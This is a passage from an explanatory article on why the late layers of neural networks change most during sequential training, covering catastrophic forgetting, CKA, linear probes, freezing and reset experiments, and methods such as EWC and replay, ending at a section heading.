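# Why the last layers of a neural network change most when it learns tasks one after another

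## Sequential training and four ways to measure change inside a network

Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of an artificial neural network to lose an ability when it trains on something new. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, using a small network that learned the "ones" addition facts and lost them as it learned the "twos". Engineers still run into the problem whenever they adapt a trained model to a new purpose. When researchers look inside a network that has forgotten, they usually find that activity near the output has changed far more than activity near the input. They disagree about why, and about whether the pattern shows where the network had stored the earlier task, and much of the disagreement is about what counts as a change.

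### One network, two tasks

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of input numbers by a table of weights, adds a list of numbers called biases, and usually applies a simple non-linear function to the result. The weights and biases are the layer's parameters, which are the same for every input and change only during training. The layer's outputs are its activations, which differ from one input to the next. In a network that classifies photographs, the first layer receives the pixels and every later layer receives the activations of the layer before it. Layers near the pixels are called early and layers near the answer are called late, though in papers they are also called lower and higher, or shallow and deep. A layer's representation is its activations on a fixed set of inputs, written as a matrix with one row for each photograph and one column for each neuron.

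The output head is the last layer of a classifier. It computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the final activations, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) points out that, because a weighted sum can only separate classes with a flat boundary, training directly pushes the end of the network to make the classes separable that way, and any such separability in earlier layers is a by-product.

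Training adjusts the parameters. A program feeds the network a batch of labelled photographs, works out a loss (a number that grows as the answers get worse), and computes a gradient for each parameter: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. *SlimFit* (2023), a paper on fine-tuning with less memory, writes out the arithmetic for three linear layers:

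y₁ = xW₁ + b₁, y₂ = y₁W₂ + b₂, y₃ = y₂W₃ + b₃

The gradient for W₃ combines an error signal at y₃ with the activations y₂ that enter the layer. For W₁, backpropagation carries the error signal back through W₃ and W₂ before combining it with the input x. A layer's update therefore depends on its input and on every layer between it and the loss.

In sequential training, a network trains on one task and then on a second, normally without the first task's data. For example, in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2021) used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained networks to tell aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer apart (the old task), and then trained the same networks on dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks (the new task). Forgetting is the fall in old-task performance after training on the new task. In one of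 their networks, old-task accuracy fell from 87% to 48%. Fine-tuning a pretrained model is sequential training with two steps.

Which layers can cause forgetting depends on whether the tasks share a head. Ramasesh and colleagues gave each half of CIFAR-10 its own head, so a later test on cats and deer uses the head from the first round of training. Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues (2026) also use separate heads in *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* and freeze the old ones, so they attribute all forgetting to changes in the shared layers. Other experiments use a single head for every task. In one, Ramasesh and colleagues trained networks to sort photographs from CIFAR-100, a sister collection with finer classes, into 20 broad groups, and swapped the members of each group between tasks. Aquatic mammals changed from dolphins to whales, and household electrical devices from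 lamps to televisions. The single head keeps training on the new task, so its own changes can also contribute to forgetting.

### Changed parameters and changed activations

Training on a new task can change a layer's parameters or its representation of the same photographs, and either can change without the other.

Suppose a network has one neuron in each of two layers and no biases or non-linear functions. The early weight is 2, the late weight is 3 and the input is 1, so the activations are 2 and then 6. If training on a new task moves the early weight to 4 and leaves the late weight alone, the late activation doubles to 12 even though the late layer's only parameter has not changed. If training instead moves the early weight to 4 and the late weight to 1.5, the late parameter halves but the late activation is still 6.

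The same bookkeeping works for whole layers. Write H for the activations that enter a layer on the old photographs and W for its weights, and write H′ and W′ for the same quantities after new-task training. Before any non-linear function, and leaving biases aside, the layer's output changes by

H′W′ − HW = H(W′ − W) + (H′ − H)W′

The term H(W′ − W) is the layer's own change, which comes from its new parameters. The term (H′ − H)W′ is inherited change, which comes from altered inputs. With the weights 4 and 1.5, the own change is 2 × (1.5 − 3) = −3, the inherited change is (4 − 2) × 1.5 = 3, and they cancel. The split is partly a convention, because one could instead multiply the change in inputs by the old weights and count the remainder as the layer's own change. Under either convention, the first layer has no inherited change because the photographs stay the same, while the last layer's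 inherited change can come from every layer before it.

In Marchetta and colleagues' two-layer model, a frozen unit takes in the data directly, so its output cannot change. In an 18-layer image network, they froze the units that mattered most to the old task, but old-task activity still drifted. They expect the main cause to be inherited change, which comes from altered inputs from the layers below. Aguilar (2026) makes the same point in *What Should We Freeze?* about any frozen neuron whose upstream neighbours keep training. As a remedy, Aguilar tests cutting the connections from trainable neurons into frozen ones in networks whose wiring allows it.

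Researchers measure changes in parameters and representations differently. For parameters, *Does Continual Learning Equally Forget All Parameters?* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) takes the absolute difference in each parameter between the same epoch (one pass through the data) of two successive tasks and averages it over the layer. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) divides the size of a layer's update by the size of its weights, ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖. For representations, Billa runs the same 290 inputs through a language model before and after fine-tuning and compares the activations at seven depths. A claim that the late layers change most needs to specify the measure, because the choice can reverse the answer. Using their parameter measure, Zhao and colleagues found that among the convolutional layers of two image networks, the ones closest to the input changed most.

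### Centred kernel alignment: has the activity changed?

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is the usual measure of representational change. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing layers of neural networks. Let X hold a layer's activations on a set of photographs before new-task training and Y its activations on the same photographs afterwards. Centre both by subtracting from each column its mean. Linear CKA is then

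CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ᵀ marks the transposed matrix and ‖M‖ is the Frobenius norm: square every entry of M, add the squares up and take the square root. The score runs from 0 to 1, and 1 − CKA serves as a measure of change.

The dot product of two photographs' rows of activations is large when the layer responds to them similarly. Computing it for every pair, before and after the network learns the new task, gives two tables of similarities. CKA is the cosine of the angle between these tables, so it stays near 1 as long as photographs that produced similar activations before still do.

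A small example shows the arithmetic. Let a layer have two neurons, and let it respond to four old-task photographs, two cats and two deer, as follows:

- cats: (1, 1) and (1, −1)
- deer: (−1, 1) and (−1, −1)

Both columns of X already sum to zero. XᵀX is a two-by-two table with 4 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so its norm is √32, about 5.66. Comparing X with itself gives 32 / (5.66 × 5.66) = 1. If new-task training doubles every activation, the numerator and denominator both become 128, and CKA is still 1. If training rotates the four points about the origin, every dot product stays the same, so CKA is also 1. If the second neuron instead outputs zero for every point, only the first column is left. Then YᵀX is (4, 0), with squared norm 16, YᵀY is 4, and CKA is 16 / (5.66 × 4), about 0.71.

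(Anyone who checks this against the literature may get a strange answer. An appendix by Ramasesh and colleagues and *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) both print the norms in the denominator as squares. That is a misprint. With it, X compared with itself would score 1/32.)

Kornblith and colleagues wanted a score that ignores rotation and uniform scaling. Neurons in two separately trained networks have no common order, so a useful score has to ignore reordering, which is a special case of the rotations and reflections that CKA ignores. Kornblith and colleagues chose not to ignore every invertible linear transformation, because a score that does so cannot tell representations apart once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples.

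Sequential training compares the same network before and after, so the neurons have kept their places and the old head still has one fixed weight attached to each of them. Suppose the head answers "cat" when the first neuron is positive and "deer" when it is negative. A half turn flips the sign of every activation, sending (1, 1) to (−1, −1). The head now calls both cats deer and both deer cats, but CKA is still exactly 1. A less artificial example is when training shuffles the neurons that feed the head. *Probing Representation Forgetting* notes that accuracy can then collapse although the layer has lost nothing useful.

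### Linear probes: can the old task still be read?

A linear probe tests whether a linear classifier can still sort a layer's activations, which the half turn does not change. Alain and Bengio hold the network fixed and train a new linear classifier, softmax(Wh + b), to predict the labels from one layer's activations h. They place such probes at many points in the network. No gradient flows from the probe back into the network, so probing doesn't change it, and the probe's training can't get stuck in a false optimum. After new-task training, a probe trained on old-task photographs shows whether a new head could still sort them. *Probing Representation Forgetting* defines representation forgetting as the drop in the best such probe's accuracy between the end of old-task training and some later point.

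Applied to the four photographs, the unchanged head, a fresh probe and CKA give quite different verdicts:

| What happens to the two neurons | CKA | Old head, correct | New probe, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both double | 1 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Quarter turn | 1 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Half turn | 1 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the first stays active | 0.71 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the second stays active | 0.71 | none: every score is 0 | 2 of 4 |

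The two turns cause forgetting only at the head, so a new head would fix it. In the last row, the layer itself no longer separates cats from deer. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes a growing literature that distinguishes these two kinds of forgetting. CKA does not distinguish them. It gives the same 0.71 to a change that does not harm the old task and to one that destroys it, because it counts all the variation in a layer's activity, whether or not the old task depends on it.

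A good probe score shows that the information is there, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that later layers may not use it. A bad score does not prove the information is absent, since it may be present in a form that no flat boundary can separate. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives sentence structure as an example. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between having information and having it in usable form by presenting a photograph of a lion as a picture and as raw hexadecimal code. The code contains more information, but only the picture would help a person recognize the lion.

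### Freezing and reset: which layers need to change, and which changes did the damage?

CKA and probes examine activations after the fact. Freezing and reset intervene on parameters.

Freezing a layer means holding its parameters fixed while the rest of the network trains on the new task. The experimenter then compares new-task accuracy with that of a network in which every layer was free to change. If accuracy holds up, learning the new task did not require that layer to change. Ramasesh and colleagues freeze a contiguous block of layers that starts at the input, and extend it upwards step by step. The frozen layers then have no trainable layers below them, so their representations stay fixed along with their parameters. (Normalisation statistics, which some networks update as data passes through, must also be fixed.) Freezing only a middle layer does not guarantee this. In the *SlimFit*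 example, the error signal still passes back through the frozen layer and updates the first one, which can change the frozen layer's representations.

Ramasesh and colleagues used CKA to examine what happens to a layer when it is free to train, because freezing a layer shows only whether the network can learn the new task without changing that layer. Accuracy on the new task does not measure how much of the old task the network retains.

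In layer reset, the experimenter saves the network's parameters at the end of old-task training, trains the whole network on the new task, then restores the saved parameters in some layers and tests the old task without further training. If accuracy recovers, the changes to those layers caused the forgetting. Resetting no layers leaves the network that forgot, and resetting all of them, including the head, restores the original, so only partial resets are informative. Ramasesh and colleagues reset layers from the output down and from the input up, and compare how quickly old-task accuracy recovers as more layers are reset. In a variant, they leave the early layers as they were after new-task training, reset the later ones, and retrain those on the old task. This shows whether the later layers can still use the altered early activations for the old task.

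Resetting a layer restores its parameters but not its inputs, so it can lead to a different conclusion from CKA. In the earlier network with one neuron per layer, the old task needs a final activation of 6. If training changes only the early weight, from 2 to 4, the late activation rises to 12, but resetting the late layer has no effect because its weight never changed. If training instead changes the weights to 4 and 1.5, the output is still 6, so the network still performs the old task. Resetting only the late layer would then return its weight to 3 and raise the output to 12, which is wrong for that task.

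## The experiments that located forgetting in the late layers

The evidence that forgetting occurs mainly in the late layers comes largely from Ramasesh and colleagues, who ran the freezing, CKA and reset tests on the same kinds of network. They released a first version of the work in July 2020 and published an expanded one at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021. The results support one another, but each test leaves some questions unanswered, and together they show less about early layers than a quick reading suggests.

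### Tasks, networks and training

Most of the evidence comes from the two pairs of tasks already described. One pair is the two halves of CIFAR-10, with a separate head for each. The other is the CIFAR-100 groups whose members change, with a single head. To check that the choice of classes did not matter, Ramasesh and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with three other divisions, one of which was the original with the tasks in reverse order.

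They also used two larger collections: CelebA, which contains photographs of celebrities' faces, and ImageNet, a much bigger set of pictures of everyday objects and animals. For CelebA, one task used pictures of men and the other pictures of women, and the network had to predict either whether the person was smiling or whether the mouth was open. They used ImageNet mostly to study how forgetting depends on the similarity between the two tasks, and old-task performance fell by 9 to 37 points depending on the pairing. Their caption for the CKA results lists ImageNet, but none of the five plots above it shows ImageNet, so the published evidence about which layers change comes from CIFAR and CelebA.

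The experiments used three standard network designs. VGG is a plain chain of layers. ResNet adds shortcuts that carry a block's input past the block and add it to the output. In DenseNet, each layer also receives the outputs of the earlier layers in its block. These extra connections give early activity a more direct route to the end of the network, so a pattern that appears both with and without them is less likely to be specific to one design. Ramasesh and colleagues divide each network into stages, or groups of neighbouring layers, and report their results by stage. Their VGG has five stages of two convolutional layers each. The stages have 16, 32, 64, 128 and 128 channels, where a channel is the output of one learned filter across the whole picture. ResNet and DenseNet have an initial convolution followed by four stages.

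Ramasesh and colleagues trained the networks using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the current one, and batches of 128 photographs. They kept the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, constant at 0.01 for VGG and 0.03 for the other two. They trained for 30 epochs per task on CIFAR-10 and usually 60 or 90 on CIFAR-100, which was enough for the networks to fit the training photographs. They did not use data augmentation, the common practice of cropping or flipping pictures to get more variety. When the CIFAR-10 networks moved to the new task, the new head started from random weights.

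All of the networks forgot the old task. According to a table in the paper, old-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 77% to 59% in ResNet, from 80% to 59% in VGG, and by about twice as much in DenseNet.

### Freezing from the input upward

In the first experiment, Ramasesh and colleagues froze different numbers of stages, starting from the input, and plotted accuracy on the new task against the number frozen. Freezing no stages is ordinary sequential training, and freezing all of them leaves only the head able to learn.

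They report that freezing the lowest stages had very little effect on new-task accuracy, across all the designs and tasks they tried. They give no figures for individual stages, but the accuracy axes of their plots are labelled from 60% to 80% for VGG on CIFAR-10 and from 70% to 90% for ResNet, so the whole effect of freezing, from no stages to all of them, spans roughly 20 points. Even when every stage was frozen after training only on aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, a new head could recognise classes such as frogs and ships with accuracy well above the 20% expected from guessing among five classes.

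So the early stages do not need to change for the network to learn the new task. The experiment cannot show whether they would change if they were trained, because a frozen layer cannot change. The 2020 preprint by Ramasesh and colleagues nevertheless took the result to show that the lowest layers' representations "are not forgetting (changing)". The ICLR version says only that the network may be reusing early features for both tasks, and then uses CKA to test whether it does.

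The experiments froze stages only from the input upward, so they don't show whether the network could have learned the new task just as well with its late stages fixed and its early ones free. In a network with one neuron per layer, weights of 2 and 3 turn an input of 1 into 6. If the new task needs an output of 12, doubling either weight will work. If the network still learns with the early weight frozen, that shows that changing the late weight is enough, but not that it is necessary or that training would mainly change that weight if both were free.

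The score also doesn't involve the old task. Concluding that forgetting doesn't happen in certain stages because freezing them doesn't hurt new learning assumes that the parameters the new task needs are also the ones whose changes hurt the old task. That assumption can fail. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) freezes one group of parameters at a time while a language model trains on new text, and measures how much forgetting each freeze prevents. The most striking group is in the output embeddings, the table that turns the last representation into a score for each word. Freezing the entries with the smallest recorded gradients, which the paper links to words missing from the new data, removed between 31% and 51% of the forgetting in five settings without harming learning of the new material. Ramasesh and colleagues' criterion would not identify those entries as a source of forgetting, because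 the model can learn just as well without changing them. Freezing the matching entries at the input end made almost no difference to forgetting, whereas freezing upper parts of the model's body reduced new learning by between 9% and 41%.

Freezing did not help in one small model, Pythia-160M, when it was trained at its highest learning rate, because forgetting was too severe. Still, this design is better suited to finding where forgetting happens than Ramasesh and colleagues' freezing experiment, since it measures forgetting. Their experiment is better understood as a test of how reusable the early stages are. They later relied on its result, together with the others, when they built a simplified mathematical model in which only the end of the network learns the new task.

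### Comparing activity before and after the new task

For the CKA experiment, Ramasesh and colleagues left every stage free and compared its activations on old-task photographs before and after new-task training. Their plots show curves without printed values. However, *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, which reran the CIFAR-10 experiment with the same networks and training procedure, prints the original CKA values for most stages:

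| Measuring point, from input to output | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Second | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Third | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Fourth | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Fifth | 0.31 | not printed |
| Sixth | 0.22 | VGG has five |

Its text adds that similarity ended at about 0.2 in both networks.

These measurements add something the freezing experiments could not show, which is that the early stages change only a little when they are free to change. In ResNet, the network's state before and after learning a new task is almost the same at the first measuring point but has little in common at the last. Nearly two-thirds of the total drop in similarity occurs between the fourth and fifth points.

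The activity entering that part of the network still resembled the old activity fairly well, with a CKA score of 0.78, but the activity leaving it scored only 0.31. Altered inputs alone would be unlikely to produce such a drop, so the layers in between probably changed a good deal themselves. This evidence is only suggestive, because a layer can amplify a small difference in its input into a large one in its output, and CKA gives one number for the combined result. A low score also doesn't by itself show that performance on the old task suffered.

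The size of the change also varies widely between tasks. On the shifted CIFAR-100 tasks, the labels on the CKA axis go no lower than 0.7 for ResNet and DenseNet, and on CelebA no lower than 0.75. The late stages still changed most, but they stayed far more similar to their state before the new task than the late stages in the CIFAR-10 experiment did. One reason may be that the old and new tasks in those pairs are more alike. For example, telling smiling women from unsmiling women is much the same task as telling smiling men from unsmiling men.

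Another reason for the steep CIFAR-10 profile may be the new head. It starts from random weights, so the error signals it first sends back into the late stages depend at least as much on those weights as on the new photographs. Ramasesh and colleagues separately tested training only the new head for up to five epochs before training the rest of the network. All three designs then forgot less, with little loss of accuracy on the new task. They concluded that part of the forgetting comes from the random head and the rest of the network adapting to each other. The CIFAR-100 networks avoid this effect because they keep the same head from the old task. The steep CIFAR-10 profile may therefore be partly due to the untrained head rather than to the late layers alone.

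Late activity changed a lot even though the late weights did not move further than the earlier ones, which rules out the simplest explanation of the profile. In an appendix, Ramasesh and colleagues plot the distance between each stage's weights at the end of the old task and at the end of the new one. The last stages did not stand out, and by mean distance the late weights tended to move less, as they did on the parameter measure of Zhao and colleagues.

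*Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). AstroVink* (2026) later reported broadly the same pattern in a very different network, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and passes them through a series of identical blocks. Its developers fine-tuned it on images from the Euclid space telescope to find gravitational lenses, which are galaxies whose gravity bends the light of objects behind them. They used CKA to compare the model before and after fine-tuning. Of its twelve blocks, the last three changed most and blocks 3 to 9 stayed fairly stable, but blocks 1 and 2 also changed substantially.

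The astronomers needed more than CKA to decide which blocks to freeze. The CKA scores alone might have led them to leave the first two blocks free to train, but a linear probe showed that those blocks carried little information for separating lenses from other galaxies. Probe accuracy stayed below 80% up to block 8 and jumped to 92% at block 9, so they froze blocks 1 to 8 and trained the rest. Their choice was sensible, and it shows that a large change in a layer's activity does not establish that the layer matters to the task.

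Ramasesh and colleagues found that late-stage activity on old-task photographs came to lie along much the same directions as activity on new-task photographs. They also found that replay and weight penalties both keep the late stages closer to their earlier state.

### Resetting from the top and from the bottom

CKA shows that the late stages changed, and the reset experiment tests whether those changes caused the forgetting. Ramasesh and colleagues ran it in two series, one working down from the last stage and the other working up from the first. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the old task's head was never trained on the new task, so it didn't need resetting.

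Resetting stages from the top recovered much more old-task accuracy than resetting the same number from the bottom. The paper plots this as curves for the three CIFAR-10 networks but doesn't give their numerical values.

This is stronger evidence than CKA because it measures performance on the old task. The top-down half is also quite a demanding test. If a layer's inputs are H before new-task training and H′ after, then restoring its old weights W makes it compute H′W instead of the original HW. The difference, (H′ − H)W, is the damage that the altered inputs can still do. Since accuracy recovers, that damage must be modest for the old head, which has fixed weights and cannot adapt to a rotated or reshuffled version of the old activity.

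The bottom-up half is harder to interpret. Putting back the early stages produces a network that never existed during training. Its early stages date from the end of the old task, and its late stages have spent 30 epochs adjusting to inputs from early stages that had moved on. If such a network does badly on the old task, its late stages may have lost what they knew, or the two halves may simply no longer fit together. A reset cannot tell these apart. (The top-down network is a hybrid too, but it performs well, so the mismatch evidently did not hurt it much.)

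Recent experiments with language models suggest that the fit between layers is a real concern. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) swaps blocks of layters between a base model and its fine-tuned version, in both directions. Swapping early or late layers hurt performance, while swapping middle layers did little harm and occasionally helped slightly. The paper's explanation is that the middle layers are less tightly coupled to the layers on either side. If that is right, the harm from a swap depends on both what the swapped layers had learned and how closely they had adapted to their neighbours.

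Counting in stages is also a problem because the later stages have far more weights. A 3-by-3 convolution with a input channels and b output channels has 9ab weights, so the first stage of the VGG has 9 × (3 × 16 + 16 × 16) = 2,736 weights and the fifth has 9 × (128 × 128 + 128 × 128) = 294,912. The last two stages together hold about 88% of the convolutional weights, and the first two hold less than 3%. Resetting the last two stages therefore restores roughly thirty times as many weights as resetting the first two. The ResNet's weights are also concentrated in the later stages, because its channels double towards the output.

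Resetting the late stages of these networks to their old weights does restore performance on the old task, while resetting the early stages mostly does not. But this doesn't show that a late weight matters more for forgetting than an early one, because the late stages may have more effect only because they contain most of the weights. A fair test of position would reset equal numbers of weights at each end. In its freezing experiments, *A Deafening Silence* compares the output embeddings with an equal number of parameters elsewhere in the model and finds that location still matters. The image-network study has no equivalent control.

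### Retraining the late stages, and giving each task its own

In the reset-and-retrain variant, Ramasesh and colleagues trained the reset late stages on the old task again, on top of early stages that the new task had altered.

Retraining only the last couple of stages, with all earlier ones frozen, brought accuracy on the old task nearly back to where it had been before the network forgot, and in some cases higher. The researchers suggest that training on the new task may have improved the middle of the network for the old one. A related experiment is consistent with this. One network trained on the old task for 270 epochs, while another trained for 90 epochs on the old task, 90 on the new one and 90 on the old one again. The second network lost its old-task accuracy during the middle phase but recovered it quickly and ended up ahead of the first, despite spending a third of its training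 on a different task. The gain was clearest in ResNet and smaller in VGG and DenseNet.

*Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) reports a similar result with a lighter form of recovery. The network's accuracy on its first task had fallen from 54.8% to zero, and a new linear head trained on the frozen network recovered 41.5% accuracy. When the researchers ran the recovery test separately at each layer, the first two layers gave 66.9% and 66.2%, both above the original 54.8%. The researchers take this as a sign that later training refined the early layers. That may be so, but a freshly trained classifier on an early layer might have beaten the network's original output even before the later training started.

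Retraining leaves open the larger question of whether the early stages retained anything from the old task. Because it uses the old task's data, it measures how well the network can relearn that task on top of its current early stages, and good early features for photographs would help with that wherever they came from. A network trained only on the new task would be a useful control. If its early stages supported old-task learning equally well, the recovery would be a sign of general-purpose features rather than anything retained from the old task. Ramasesh and colleagues did not run that comparison in this experiment, but they showed separately that a simple linear model can recover much of the lost accuracy from the activations of a network that has forgotten, and that it does far worse with those of an untrained network.

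In the last experiment, which reset nothing, Ramasesh and colleagues gave each task its own copy of the deepest stages and let the two tasks share the rest. The shared stages trained on the old task and then the new one, while the old task's private stages stopped changing when that task ended. The researchers added private stages one at a time, starting from the output. Old-task accuracy after new-task training rose sharply with each addition. In all three designs, two private stages recovered a significant fraction of the lost accuracy, though the paper doesn't give the exact fraction.

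On the old task, such a network combines old late stages with early stages that have since trained on something else, as a network does after a top-down reset. The two experiments are therefore less independent than they look, and their agreement is unsurprising. The second experiment also shows that the recovery doesn't depend on the early stages having trained underneath the same late stages that are later put back, because here they trained underneath the new task's own late stages.

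Private stages only work when the network is given the task each photograph belongs to, so the experiment covers CIFAR-10, where each task has its own head, and leaves out the CIFAR-100 tasks. Ramasesh and colleagues present the experiment as evidence about forgetting and say they are not proposing private stages as a remedy. With two private stages, the VGG needs a separate copy of nearly nine-tenths of its convolutional weights for every task, which is not far from training a new network each time.

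### Small networks, two tasks and a constant learning rate

The networks and images in these experiments are tiny by current standards. The VGG has fewer than 600,000 convolutional weights, and CIFAR photographs are 32 by 32 pixels. To check whether network size mattered, Ramasesh and colleagues widened each design, varying its parameter count roughly tenfold. The wider networks learned each task better but forgot roughly as much.

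Pretraining seems to reduce forgetting. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of scale on catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, studied ResNets and transformers that had first trained on large datasets. These forgot much less than networks trained from scratch, and they became more resistant to forgetting as both the model and the pretraining dataset grew. The CIFAR networks in the earlier study all began the old task from random weights, so the amount of forgetting in a small network is a poor guide to how much a large pretrained model will forget during fine-tuning. Later experiments on language models address the separate question of whether the late layers still change most.

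Almost all the tests involve one old task and one new one. Over a longer sequence, the network's early stages would have many more chances to drift, and changes too small to matter after one new task might add up over ten. The two-task results don't show whether they would. The alternating experiment has three phases, but the third returns to the first task, so it tests recovery, not accumulation.

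The constant learning rate is perhaps the easiest of these limits to overlook. Engineers commonly lower the rate as training proceeds, and often fine-tune with a smaller rate than they used at first. Ramasesh and colleagues used the same rate for both tasks, even though the network could forget the first task while learning the second, and left schedules to future work. A smaller rate at the start of the second task might have changed the early and late stages in different proportions, but these experiments did not test this.

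## The view that late layers hold what is specific to each task

The most common explanation of these results is that a network's layers run from the general to the specific. Early layers respond to edges, colours and textures, which are as useful for telling ships from trucks as for telling cats from deer. Late layers combine those features into patterns, such as antlers, that matter for one set of classes. When a network trained on animals moves on to vehicles, it can keep its edge detectors, but an antler detector is of little use, so training repurposes those late neurons. The network then fails at the old task because the combinations it relied on are gone.

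This view explains why freezing the early stages does little harm to performance on the new task, why CKA falls mostly near the output, and why putting back the old late stages restores performance on the old task. It also fits the smaller late changes on CelebA, where the two tasks were very similar.

### General features early, specific features late

Researchers held this view long before they applied it to forgetting. Networks trained on natural images nearly always develop first layers that detect edges and blobs of colour, whatever the dataset. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues measured how quickly this generality declines with depth in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014). They split the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. Then they copied the first few layers of network A, froze them, added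 randomly initialised layers on top and trained those on B. If the new network did as well as one trained entirely on B, the copied features were general, at least for B.

Yosinski and colleagues also ran a control in which they copied and froze the first few layers of network B and trained new upper layers on task B itself. The frozen features came from the same task, so a drop in performance could not be due to their being too specific to another task. Performance did drop when the network was split in the middle, and the drop was worst after layers 4 and 5. They attributed it to co-adaptation, meaning that neighbouring layers had learned to work together in a way that new upper layers could not rediscover on their own.

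Layers 1 and 2 transferred from A to B almost perfectly. Accuracy dropped slightly at layer 3 and more at layers 4 to 7. Lost co-adaptation caused most of the drop at layers 3 to 5, and the features' specificity caused most of it at layers 6 and 7. Features also transferred less well when A contained man-made objects and B contained natural ones. So the experiment supports the general-to-specific account, but clear evidence of specificity comes only from the last two of the seven layers tested.

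When Yosinski and colleagues let the copied layers train on B as well, the networks were on average 1.6% more accurate than networks trained on B alone, and 2.1% more accurate if at least five layers came from A. The benefit lasted through 450,000 further training steps. Even late features learned on another task were a useful starting point, which doesn't fit well with the idea that a new task simply overwrites them.

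Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, trained two networks on CIFAR-10 and compared each layer during training with its final form. Their similarity score keeps the directions that account for 99% of a layer's variation, finds the combinations of those directions that correlate best between two layers, and averages the correlations. Layers near the input settled first and later ones followed, except for the very top layers. Freezing the layers one after another from the input upward during training saved computation and appeared to improve accuracy on unseen photographs. If early layers settle this soon, they may have little left to learn when a new task arrives, provided it needs the same features. The experiment had only one task, so it could not test that condition.

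### The new task takes over the old task's directions

If late layers are specific to a task, the new task should not merely disturb them but take them over. To check this, Ramasesh and colleagues measured whether a layer's activity on two sets of photographs varies along the same directions. A layer with p neurons turns each photograph into a point in p-dimensional space. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the perpendicular direction with the next most spread, and so on. Let V hold the top k directions for one set of photographs, one per column, and U the top k for the other set. Their subspace similarity is

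SubspaceSim = (1/k) ‖VᵀU‖²

with the same norm as in CKA. Each entry of VᵀU is the cosine of the angle between a direction from one set and a direction from the other. The score is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same subspace, and 0 if every direction in one is perpendicular to every direction in the other. Suppose a layer has three neurons and k is 2. If activity on the old photographs varies along neurons 1 and 2, and activity on the new ones along neurons 1 and 3, VᵀU has a single 1 and three zeros, and the score is 1/2.

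Unlike CKA, this score can compare responses to different photographs, because it doesn't pair the photographs up. It also changes when a rotation moves activity into a different subspace, whereas CKA does not. Ramasesh and colleagues chose k so that the top k directions captured 80% of the variance in the final layer. This took three directions for their ResNet on CIFAR-10, four for their VGG, and never more than seven. In a layer of 128 neurons, two random four-dimensional subspaces would score about 4/128, or 0.03, on average, so a high score is very unlikely to be due to chance.

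In the early stages, activity on old and new photographs lay along similar directions, which fits the idea that the tasks share features there. In the late stages, training on the new task left activity on the old photographs with little resemblance to what it had been before, but very similar to activity on the new photographs. Late activity on cats and deer had moved into the subspace used for dogs and trucks. Ramasesh and colleagues call this subspace erasure, and found it in all three designs and on CelebA.

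"Erasure" is a strong word for this finding. The new head has only five classes to separate, so training on the new task will strengthen a few directions in the late layers, and the activations for any photographs will then vary mostly along those directions. The score ignores all but the top k directions, so if the old task's signal survived in the tenth-strongest, a score with k = 3 would miss it, though a linear probe might detect it. The finding does show that the strongest late activity now follows the new task.

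### How replay and weight penalties steady the late layers

Methods that reduce forgetting offer another test, because the view implies that they should protect the late layers. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) comes from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, who used it to train networks on sequences of handwritten-digit tasks and Atari games. It slows learning on the weights that matter most to the old task by adding a penalty to the new task's loss:

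L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is a parameter's value at the end of old-task training, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that parameter. Ramasesh and colleagues calculated Fᵢ by averaging the squared gradient over 200 old-task photographs. If F is 4 for one weight and 0.1 for another, the penalty for moving the first is forty times the penalty for moving the second by the same amount.

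Synaptic intelligence (SI) uses a penalty of the same form but computes each weight's importance during old-task training, by multiplying each step the weight takes by its gradient and summing the results. It sets the coefficient so that moving a weight as far as it moved on the old task adds a penalty equal to the reduction in loss from the original movement. Replay adds no penalty and mixes stored old-task photographs into the new training data.

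All three methods raised the CKA scores of the late stages, even when applied weakly. With EWC and SI, late activity on the old photographs stayed close to the subspace of the new ones, and the old task's directions changed less than in an unprotected network. Ramasesh and colleagues conclude that these two penalties lead the network to reuse the same late features for both tasks, while replay leads it to store them in orthogonal subspaces, where they cannot interfere.

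The evidence for the conclusion about replay is weaker than the word "orthogonal" suggests. In the plots that vary the amount of replay, late overlap falls as replay increases, but the axis labels run only from 0.7 to 1, and orthogonal subspaces would score 0.

The fact that all three methods stabilize the late layers is also weaker evidence for this view than it seems. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the old head is fixed and takes its input from the last stage, so any method that preserves the old answers has to preserve most of what that head uses, whether or not the late layers hold task-specific knowledge.

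### A model in which only the last layer learns

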